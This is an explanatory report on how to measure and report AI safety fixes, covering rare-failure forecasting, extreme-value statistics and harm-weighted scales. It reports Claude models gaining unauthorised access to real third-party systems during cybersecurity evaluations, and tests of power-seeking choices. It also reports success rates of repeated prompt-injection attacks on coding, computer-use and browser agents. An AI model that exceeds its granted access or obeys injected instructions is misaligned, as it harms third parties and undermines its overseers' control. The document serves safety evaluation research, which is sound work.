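A test with a few thousand prompts may contain no failures even if a large deployment would have many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these failures from the small probabilities that a test can still measure. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If a deployment has n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

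1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n. In practice, a few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high the highest ones will be:

1. They convert each test query's elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores and record the share of test queries that score at least as high as each one.
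3. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share as a function of the score.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives the score to expect from the worst query among n.

The method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches that of a Gumbel distribution, where the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. As a result, −ln p for the worst of n queries shrinks as a power of n.

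For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If that ratio holds, two more tenfold increases give 6.91 × 0.75² = 3.89, which is a probability of 2% for the worst query in 100,000. The probability for the worst query in a million is 5%. These figures are this report's own arithmetic from invented inputs.

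To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not been trained as assistants. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, or of a telling keyword within it, which takes much less compute than sampling many responses. In a second set of tests, they used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, to measure how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions.

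The table compares the errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. An error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
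| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method is consistently better, but its errors are still large. An error of 1.3 corresponds to a factor of 20, so when the forecast risk is 1%, the actual risk could easily be 0.05% or 20% (own arithmetic). The method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when it used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

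Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But they chose substances for which the method would be useful and whose probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, so this accuracy may not extend to much rarer failures.

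Their largest deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and the queries always came from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their queries when something fails. The extrapolation also assumes a smooth tail. Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and all the others have one in a billion. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous kind. The estimated chance of any failure in a million queries would then be 0.1%, but the true chance is 99.3% (own arithmetic). Fitting a line through the test's ten highest scores would not reveal the problem.

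### Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 under repeated prompt injection

Developers increasingly publish attack success rates at several attempt counts. In the July 2026 system card describing Claude Opus 5's safety tests, Anthropic compares the model with Claude Opus 4.8 on four prompt-injection tests. The security firm Gray Swan helped build the first test and supplied the attack tool for the coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic developed the browser test itself.

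The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and without additional safeguards. For the last three tests, "one attempt" is the average over all attempts, and the row below it gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last three columns are own arithmetic:

| Test and number of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Difference in points | Failure rate divided by | Odds of failure divided by |
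|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed scenarios, 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixed scenarios, 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Coding, 1 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 6.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Coding, 200 | 57.5% (23 of 40) | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 25 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Computer use, 1 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 6.6 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Computer use, 200 | 50% (7 of 14) | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 43 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Browser, 1 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 28 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
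| Browser, 10 | 62.8% (81 of 129) | 8.5% (11 of 129) | 54 | 7.4 | 18.1 |

Whether repeated attempts widen or narrow the gap between the models depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap grows on all four tests. As a ratio of failure rates, it shrinks on every test except the mixed scenarios. The comparison there is uncertain because of rounding, which means the ratio for one attempt could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. In odds, the browser gap grows and the coding gap shrinks.

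Coding shows the largest change. With zero failures as the reference, Opus 5 closed 92% of the gap for one attempt and 43% for 200. Anthropic made 8,000 attempts on each model, and about 562 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 45 against Opus 5. In the scenarios that the attacker broke at least once, the average success rate fell from 12.2% to 1.7%, a factor of 7, but the number of such scenarios fell by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacks succeeding less often, not from scenarios becoming unbreakable, and 200 attempts were often enough for at least one success (own arithmetic).

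The 43% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 scenarios. Treating the results as independent samples gives a 95% interval from about 5% to 66%. Testing both models on the same scenarios may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the published totals don't show which scenarios each model failed.

The failure rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken can rank systems differently. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.8 failed in 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking and 6.21% without, but the attacker broke seven scenarios with thinking and nine without. This reversal could easily be noise, but a real one is also possible, because the share of broken scenarios depends on how failures are spread across scenarios as well as on the average failure rate.

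Anthropic cautions that these attackers had unusual advantages, since they could optimise attacks against the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each attempt increases their risk of detection, so a test with 200 attempts may overstate k for a well-monitored product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on all its prompt-injection tests.

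Failure rates depend on the route of an attack as well as the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for injections sent directly to GPT-5.6 and higher rates for those that arrived through tools and external content. Calculating a single failure rate for a deployed product would require weighting each route by how often attackers use it.

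### Counting failures in deployment

A public list of incidents from real use can't replace testing, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of opportunities to fail and the number of failures that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates both problems. During cybersecurity evaluations with a misconfigured internet connection, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity.

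Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, or 4.7 nines of reliability, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million, or 8.1 nines (own arithmetic). Neither is a usable failure rate for Claude, because the model probably had no comparable opportunity to fail in most of the transcripts in the wider scan. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of denominator would change the result here far more than most safety fixes would.

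A long run without a successful attack leaves similar doubts. After 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection had failed against one system, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying AI where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, their failure would put a 95% upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (own arithmetic), and the limit does not apply to stronger attacks.

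To calculate a gap fraction from deployment data, researchers would also need comparable records for the baseline and the reference. Users, attackers and monitoring all change between model releases. Attackers may give up on a model that has become harder to fool, or concentrate on one that has become more valuable to attack. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the incident count alone whether a drop in reports after an update came from a safer model, fewer attacks or poorer detection.

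## Which scale tracks risk

A safety team that wants to prevent damage can choose a scale by asking how the damage depends on the failure rate. The usual starting point is expected harm, which is the number of uses times the probability of failure times the harm per failure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to people who misuse AI. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage from a success, then adds up the results.

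### When the failure rate measures harm

Take the worked case again, with failure rates of 40% at the baseline, 10% after the fix and 1% for the reference. If each model handles 1,000 requests a day and every failure costs $100, the expected daily harm is $40,000, $10,000 and $1,000. The gap fraction in dollars is

(10,000 − 40,000) / (1,000 − 40,000) = 0.77

which is the same as in failure rate, because the number of requests and the cost per failure multiply all three scores and cancel. The 77% is therefore more than a fact about test scores. It is the share of the harm separating the baseline from the reference that the fix removed. (Examples without a named source are invented, and their figures are own arithmetic.)

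This works if failures are equally bad and all three models get the same amount of use. The failures don't need to be independent, since expected values add up whether or not events are linked. But linked failures often make each other worse. For example, a bank can correct a hundred wrong payments more easily if they are spread over a year than if they all happen in one afternoon.

### When harm is not proportional to failures

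**One failure is catastrophic.** If the first failure does all the damage, expected harm is proportional to the chance of at least one failure, so the fraction of the gap closed depends on the number of attempts. This might seem to favour a logarithmic scale. In a forum discussion of *Nines of safety*, a proposal to measure risk in nines, one commenter argued that plain probabilities suit repeated events but not existential risk, and preferred log-odds.

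The expected loss from a one-off catastrophe is its probability times its size. Cutting the probability from 2% to 1% therefore prevents ten times as much expected loss as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%, although the two cuts are almost equal in log-odds. If even one failure is unlikely over the whole deployment, the fraction of the gap closed is nearly the same whether it is measured in the probability of at least one failure or in the failure rate. Log-odds are convenient for estimating a small probability because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, but they don't measure how much a reduction is worth.

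**Harm begins at a threshold.** Suppose staff can catch and correct up to 50 failures a day, and the rest reach customers. The three models produce 400, 100 and 10 failures a day, of which 350, 50 and 0 reach customers, so the fix closes 300/350 = 86% of the gap. If staff could correct 200 a day, the fix would close the whole gap.

Some laws also contain thresholds. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues describe as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. Reducing the casualties of a possible incident from 60 to 40 would take it below the casualty threshold, while reducing them from 400 to 60 would not, even though it would spare 17 times as many people. Such a threshold counts only the improvements that cross it, as do the all-or-nothing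 metrics behind some reported emergent abilities.

**Exposure grows with trust.** People may use a system more once it fails less. If a fix cuts the failure rate to a quarter and use then quadruples, the expected number of failures stays the same. More generally, suppose that use is proportional to 1/p^e, where p is the failure rate and e measures how strongly use responds. Total harm is then proportional to p^(1 − e):

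| Response of use, e | Harm removed by the fix | Gap fraction in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (use stays the same) | 75% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 42% |
| 1 | 0% | no gap |

As e approaches 1, the gap fraction approaches 38%, its value on the nines scale. This happens because p^a is close to 1 + a × ln p when a is small, and both the 1 and the a cancel from the fraction. A logarithmic scale therefore follows total harm when e is close to 1, but in that case extra use cancels almost all the benefit of the fix and of the reference.

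Developers also change exposure when they decide how to release a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for models that anyone can download and modify. A fix that halves the failure rate leaves overall expected harm unchanged if the new release doubles exposure.

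**Severity varies.** A fix may remove mostly minor failures. Suppose that in 1,000 requests the baseline has 390 failures costing $1 each and 10 costing $1,000 each. After the fix there are 90 minor failures and the same 10 severe ones. The reference has 9 minor failures and 1 severe one. The costs are $10,390, $10,090 and $1,009, so the fix has closed

(10,090 − 10,390) / (1,009 − 10,390) = 3%

of the gap in harm and 77% of the gap in failure rate. Rescaling the failure rate can't correct this, because the rate has already discarded the severity of each failure.

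Researchers have begun to measure severity separately. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe responses on four levels that combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Models trained to give a safe partial answer, instead of either complying or refusing, produced less severe failures. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on tool-using agents by the actions the agents take. After a filter restricted the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached level 4 because the agent caused the harm through another channel. Without any defence, GPT-4o mini reached level 3 or above in 70% of episodes (this report's own calculation), though the binary metric counted only 48% as successful attacks. The results come from a single test suite and one family of attacks.

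*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates an agent's risk as the probability that it violates a constraint times the expected severity of the violation. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### The case for logarithmic scales

A developer with a fixed limit on acceptable harm may want to know how widely it can deploy a model. If it accepts 100 failures a day, it can serve 250 requests a day with the baseline, 1,000 with the fixed model and 10,000 with the reference. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds one nine and permits ten times as much use at the same level of harm.

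Measuring progress in log-odds is a sensible way to plan for usage that grows by several orders of magnitude. At a billion requests, a 1% failure rate means ten million failures, but a team that counted only percentage points might stop working at 1% because at most one more point remains. Engineering standards often require failure probabilities far below 1%, and Zamalloa-Chion lists several such limits in base-10 log-odds because long strings of nines are hard to read.

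But the argument for tenfold expansions doesn't lead straight to a logarithm. If every additional request is equally valuable, the natural scale is the number of requests that the limit permits. On that scale, the fix closes

(1,000 − 250) / (10,000 − 250) = 8%

of the gap, compared with 38% in nines. The logarithm is right only if going from 250 requests to 2,500 is worth as much as going from 2,500 to 25,000.

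A logarithmic scale can also make a trivial gain look large. Cutting a failure rate from 10% to 1% adds one nine, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. Over 1,000 uses, the first improvement prevents 90 failures and the second prevents 0.0009. Over a billion uses, the second prevents 900, which could matter a great deal. The number of nines should therefore be reported with the exposure. The mathematician Terence Tao makes this point in *Nines of safety* (2021), where he notes that the number of nines falls as more people face a risk or face it for longer. A system with six nines per use has about three over 1,000 uses and almost none over a million (own arithmetic).

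### Scoring rules as weights on decisions

Cross-entropy loss has a different justification, which concerns the decisions that people make with a probability. Consider a monitor that estimates the probability q that a request is harmful. An operator uses this estimate to decide whether to block the request. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless request and 1 − c the cost of letting a harmful one through, in units chosen so that the two add up to 1. Blocking is cheaper on average when

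(1 − q) × c < q × (1 − c)

which simplifies to q > c. The cost c is therefore also the threshold at which the operator should start blocking. If a missed harmful request is 99 times as costly as a needless block, c is 0.01.

A proper scoring rule is a score on which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability it really believes. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that every such rule is a weighted sum of the costs of errors at different thresholds. They credit the most general form of the result to Schervish (1989). For a harmful request, the monitor's estimate leads to the wrong decision at every threshold above q, and each of these errors costs 1 − c. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, the score is

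loss = ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1

The choice of weights produces the familiar metrics:

- If all the weight is at c = 0.5, the loss is 1 when q is below one half and 0 when it is above. This is the error rate.
- If w(c) = 2 everywhere, the loss is (1 − q)², the Brier score (in its two-outcome form, which counts the squared error once).
- If w(c) = 1 / (c(1 − c)), the 1 − c cancels. The integral of 1/c from q to 1 is −ln q, which is the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss.

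Harmless requests give the matching results, with q² for the Brier score and −ln(1 − q) for log loss.

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50% and 101 to a threshold of 1% (own arithmetic). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. Thresholds between 1% and 10% therefore count for slightly more than those between 10% and 50%, whereas in the Brier score they count for less than a quarter as much. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) adds that the log-loss weights grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite. This is why a single confident mistake can dominate an average loss.

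For a gap fraction, each metric is thus a claim about which decisions matter. Suppose that a monitor gives a harmful request a probability of 0.01 before a fix and 0.30 afterwards, and that the reference gives it 0.90:

| Metric | Baseline | After the fix | Reference | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Error at a threshold of 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
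| Brier score | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 51% |
| Log loss | 4.605 | 1.204 | 0.105 | 76% |

The fix corrects the decision for every operator with a threshold between 0.01 and 0.30. The reference would also correct it for those between 0.30 and 0.90. The last two percentages are the shares of these decisions that the fix corrects, with each decision weighted by the severity of the error and by w(c). Log loss gives the highest share because it puts the most weight on operators with very low thresholds, for whom a missed request is far worse than a false alarm.

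An operator that knows how much harm each kind of error causes it doesn't need an average over everyone else's situation. Buja and colleagues, following earlier work by Hand and Vinciotti, recommend adapting the weights to the threshold of interest. A company that blocks at 10% could report the harm from its errors at that threshold. Log loss makes more sense for a monitor that many organisations will use, where the harm from each kind of error varies and is sometimes extreme. There is no neutral default when the harm is unknown. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another and notes that they often rank forecasts differently.

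The theorem applies to probabilities that somebody uses to make a decision. A chatbot that gives an unsafe answer with a probability of 5% will give it in about 5% of conversations, without anyone applying a threshold. Its expected number of failures depends on the average probability of an unsafe answer, so the failure rate tracks harm, while cross-entropy does not. The theorem also doesn't justify using the log-odds of an overall failure rate, because log-odds are not a proper scoring rule.

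### Where rank hides the worst failures

Privacy research shows how a measure based only on ranking can miss the failures that matter most. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker scores each record and guesses "member" when the score is high enough. Researchers often summarise the attack's success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged.

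Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, object that AUC and average accuracy describe typical cases, while a privacy breach can be serious even if it affects few people. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but only the first is dangerous.

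Their experiments include the opposite case, in which a simple attack on an image classifier looked effective on average, with 60% accuracy at identifying membership when chance is 50%. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. When limited to one false positive per 1,000 non-members, it identified no members.

Now imagine a defence that replaces this second kind of weakness with the first. Average accuracy falls from 60% to 50.05%, and with pure chance as the reference the defence closes

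(50.05 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 99.5%

of the gap. Yet before the defence an attacker could not identify anyone reliably, and afterwards it can identify one user in a thousand with certainty (own arithmetic). The AUC would also be close to 50%, so it would not reveal the problem.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members that an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes so that readers can see this region. The AUC includes many thresholds that no attacker would use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites Hand's related result that the AUC of a well-calibrated classifier is a weighted sum of errors with undesirable weights.

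A low false-positive rate isn't enough either. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that it doesn't account for how rare members usually are. If an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, 91% of the records it flags are members when half of all records are, but only about 1% are when one record in 1,000 is (own arithmetic). Carlini and colleagues preferred their measure partly because it doesn't depend on the share of members, which is often unknown. This makes attacks easier to compare, but estimating the harm still requires knowing that share.

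The same difficulty affects a monitor that searches millions of ordinary requests for a few harmful ones. A developer might raise the monitor several places in a ranking without catching more harmful requests at the low false-positive rates its staff can handle.

### Risk ratios and risk differences in medicine

Medical researchers have long debated whether to report the effect of a treatment as a ratio or a difference. A treatment that cuts the risk of an illness from 40% to 10% has a risk ratio of 0.25, and so does one that cuts it from 0.4% to 0.1%. But the first prevents 300 cases per 1,000 patients and the second prevents 3.

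| | 40% → 10% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cases prevented per 1,000 patients | 300 | 3 |
| Patients treated to prevent one case | 3.3 | 333 |
| Odds divided by | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Those who favour ratios argue that ratios often vary less between groups of patients than differences do, so a doctor can combine the ratio from a trial with an individual patient's risk. Those who favour differences reply that a ratio alone doesn't show how many people benefit, which matters when treatments have side effects. Suppose one treatment prevents 300 cases per 1,000 patients, another prevents 3, and each causes an equally bad illness in 10. The first still prevents 290 cases on balance, while the second causes 7 more than it prevents. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

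The debate applies to gap fractions because, with zero failures as the reference, the gap fraction in failure rate equals what doctors call the relative risk reduction, or one minus the risk ratio. Both treatments therefore close 75% of the gap. Like a risk ratio, a measure such as safety headroom closed might carry over from a difficult benchmark to ordinary use, but researchers have to test whether it does. Neither measure is enough to judge whether a fix prevents enough failures to justify its drawbacks, such as refusing harmless requests.

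### Anchoring test scores to later outcomes

Education economists have tried to solve the scale problem by tying scores to something people care about. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined whether the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in the United States grows during the first years of school. They treated the scores as ordinal and found that plausible monotone transformations greatly reduced the gap's growth in one national survey and reversed it in another.

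In a companion study, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. The distances between scores then come from observed outcomes instead of from the test's designers. For example, if children who score 11 complete 10.6 years on average and those who score 12 complete 10.8, the two scores are 0.2 years apart.

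The method needs a correction for measurement error. Some children get high scores through luck, so the average outcome for a high score is less impressive than the outcome for children who really have that level of skill. This pulls all the rescaled scores towards the middle and makes the gap look too small. In the simplest case, Bond and Lang show that it shrinks by the factor

variance of true achievement / (variance of true achievement + variance of the error)

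Suppose the true gap stays at 0.8 years, but error makes up half the variance of scores in kindergarten and a quarter in a later grade. The measured gap would still rise from 0.4 to 0.6 years (own arithmetic). Bond and Lang used children's results on an earlier test to estimate how much error shrinks the measured gap.

Before this correction, the gap seemed to start small and grow rapidly. After it, the gap was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education in reading and almost a year in mathematics. Anchoring thus resolved the ambiguity, but only for those who accept years of education as the right outcome. The pattern was similar when the gap was measured in expected earnings, at about 10 to 12%.

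Bond and Lang also caution that an anchored score predicts an outcome but doesn't identify its causes. A low score in kindergarten may predict less education partly because the same children later attend worse schools. A safety benchmark anchored to harm would have a similar limit. If companies with careful monitoring also tend to deploy models with good scores, those scores would predict little harm even if the monitoring prevented most of the harm.

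### Can AI risk models supply an anchor?

An equivalent for AI would replace each benchmark score with the average harm from systems that had that score. Nobody has enough records of scores and harm to do this, so researchers have asked experts for estimates instead. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of an imagined cyberattack on a large company, in which criminals create and install malware. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from the benchmark Cybench. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if this was the hardest task their AI model could solve.

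Professional forecasters put the chance without AI at 25%. Experts estimated that it would rise to 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding a question. The remaining five disagreed widely.

These estimates can serve as a rough anchored scale. Take the criminals without AI as the baseline and a model that solves the hardest tasks as the reference. The models of the time had then covered anywhere from

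(30 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 13%

to

(35 − 25) / (40 − 25) = 67%

of the distance (own arithmetic, combining the ends of the two ranges freely). Human solving time gives a different answer. The models could reliably solve most tasks that took the fastest human team up to 32 minutes, which is about 10% of the 330 minutes for the hardest task shown to the experts. The anchor offers a reason to reject solving time as a scale for risk, but it is too imprecise to replace it with a single percentage.

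*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, estimating how benchmark scores affect the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased total risk. Nine human experts provided estimates for one of the attacks, and language models simulating experts provided a larger set. The language models usually predicted less risk than the human experts, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The human experts also disagreed more about harder tasks, so the link between benchmark score and risk is least certain near the top of the scale. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

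The structure of an attack also determines how much a fix is worth. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, so halving the chance of any one step halves the expected harm. But attackers can often get into a network in more than one way. If phishing works 20% of the time and a software vulnerability 30%, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.3) = 44%

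Halving the success rate of phishing reduces this to 37%, a cut of 16% (own arithmetic). The same improvement on a phishing benchmark therefore prevents different amounts of harm depending on what else the attacker can try.

Some of the uncertainty in these models does not affect the fraction of a gap closed. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. If the estimate is wrong by a constant factor, the error cancels out of the fraction, but errors in the shape of the relationship between score and harm do not. The evidence for that relationship is the weakest, and Anterola and colleagues describe their success probabilities, attack volumes and exposure factors as illustrative assumptions. For biological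 risk, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit.

Two other proposals come closer to Bond and Lang's method but have not yet produced a usable scale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks in controlled studies, then predicting this uplift from benchmark scores. Its suggested formula is a weighted sum of the scores, which assumes that every point on a benchmark matters equally. An anchor is supposed to be used to test that assumption. Bond and Lang instead let each score have its own average outcome. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a benchmark's failure rate by the prevalence of the situation in real use and the severity of the harm. It aims only for the right order of magnitude, and again treats harm as proportional to the failure rate.

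AI risk models of 2025 and 2026 therefore give a useful list of what an anchor would need, but they do not yet provide one. Their estimates mostly concern how much AI helps attackers, so they offer little guidance on failures such as sycophancy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists linking test results to real-world harm as an unsolved problem. More expert workshops could narrow the estimates, but checking them would require data on actual attacks, or at least controlled studies of people trying to carry out parts of an attack.

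### What to report

Researchers who disagree about the right scale can still agree on what a study should publish. Each view of harm requires some information beyond the gap fraction:

| If the main concern is that ... | a suitable scale is ... | and readers also need ... |
|---|---|---|
| every failure does similar, separate damage | failure rate | the expected number of uses |
| a single failure is catastrophic | chance of at least one failure | the number of attempts and results from repeated attempts |
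| use will grow as failures fall | logarithm of the failure rate, for tenfold expansions | the planned level of use and enough trials to measure rare failures |
| some failures are much worse than others | harm weighted by severity | the number of failures at each level of severity |
| people act on a monitor's estimates | cost of errors at their threshold | the threshold, the costs and the share of harmful cases |

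The simplest and most useful addition to a study is the number of failures and trials for the baseline, the fixed model and the reference, which lets readers calculate the failure rate, the log-odds and the uncertainty themselves. To calculate cross-entropy or severity, they need more data, such as the model's probabilities or a grade for each failure. Readers also need to know what the study counted as a failure, because two studies could report the same rate for very different behaviour. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, but 23 of the 76 gave no definition of harm. Another 18 left the definition to the model that judged the responses.

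Researchers should choose the reference and the scale before they see the results. In the worked case, the common scales gave values from 38% to 81%, so a team that tries several and reports the most flattering value could mislead readers even if that value is calculated correctly. Choosing in advance also requires the team to explain why its choice suits the expected harm.

Reporting a second scale shows how much the conclusion depends on the first. For most studies, failure rate and log-odds work well together because they emphasise different parts of the range. If the log-odds need a finite target, the researchers should also set and justify it in advance. A result for the worked case might read: "Failures fell from 400 to 100 in 1,000 trials, and the reference model failed 10 times. The fix closed 77% of the gap in failure rate, our planned measure, and 43% in log-odds." A reader who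 expects each failure to do about the same harm can use the first percentage, and one planning a much wider deployment can see from the counts that the fixed model would still fail ten times as often as the reference.
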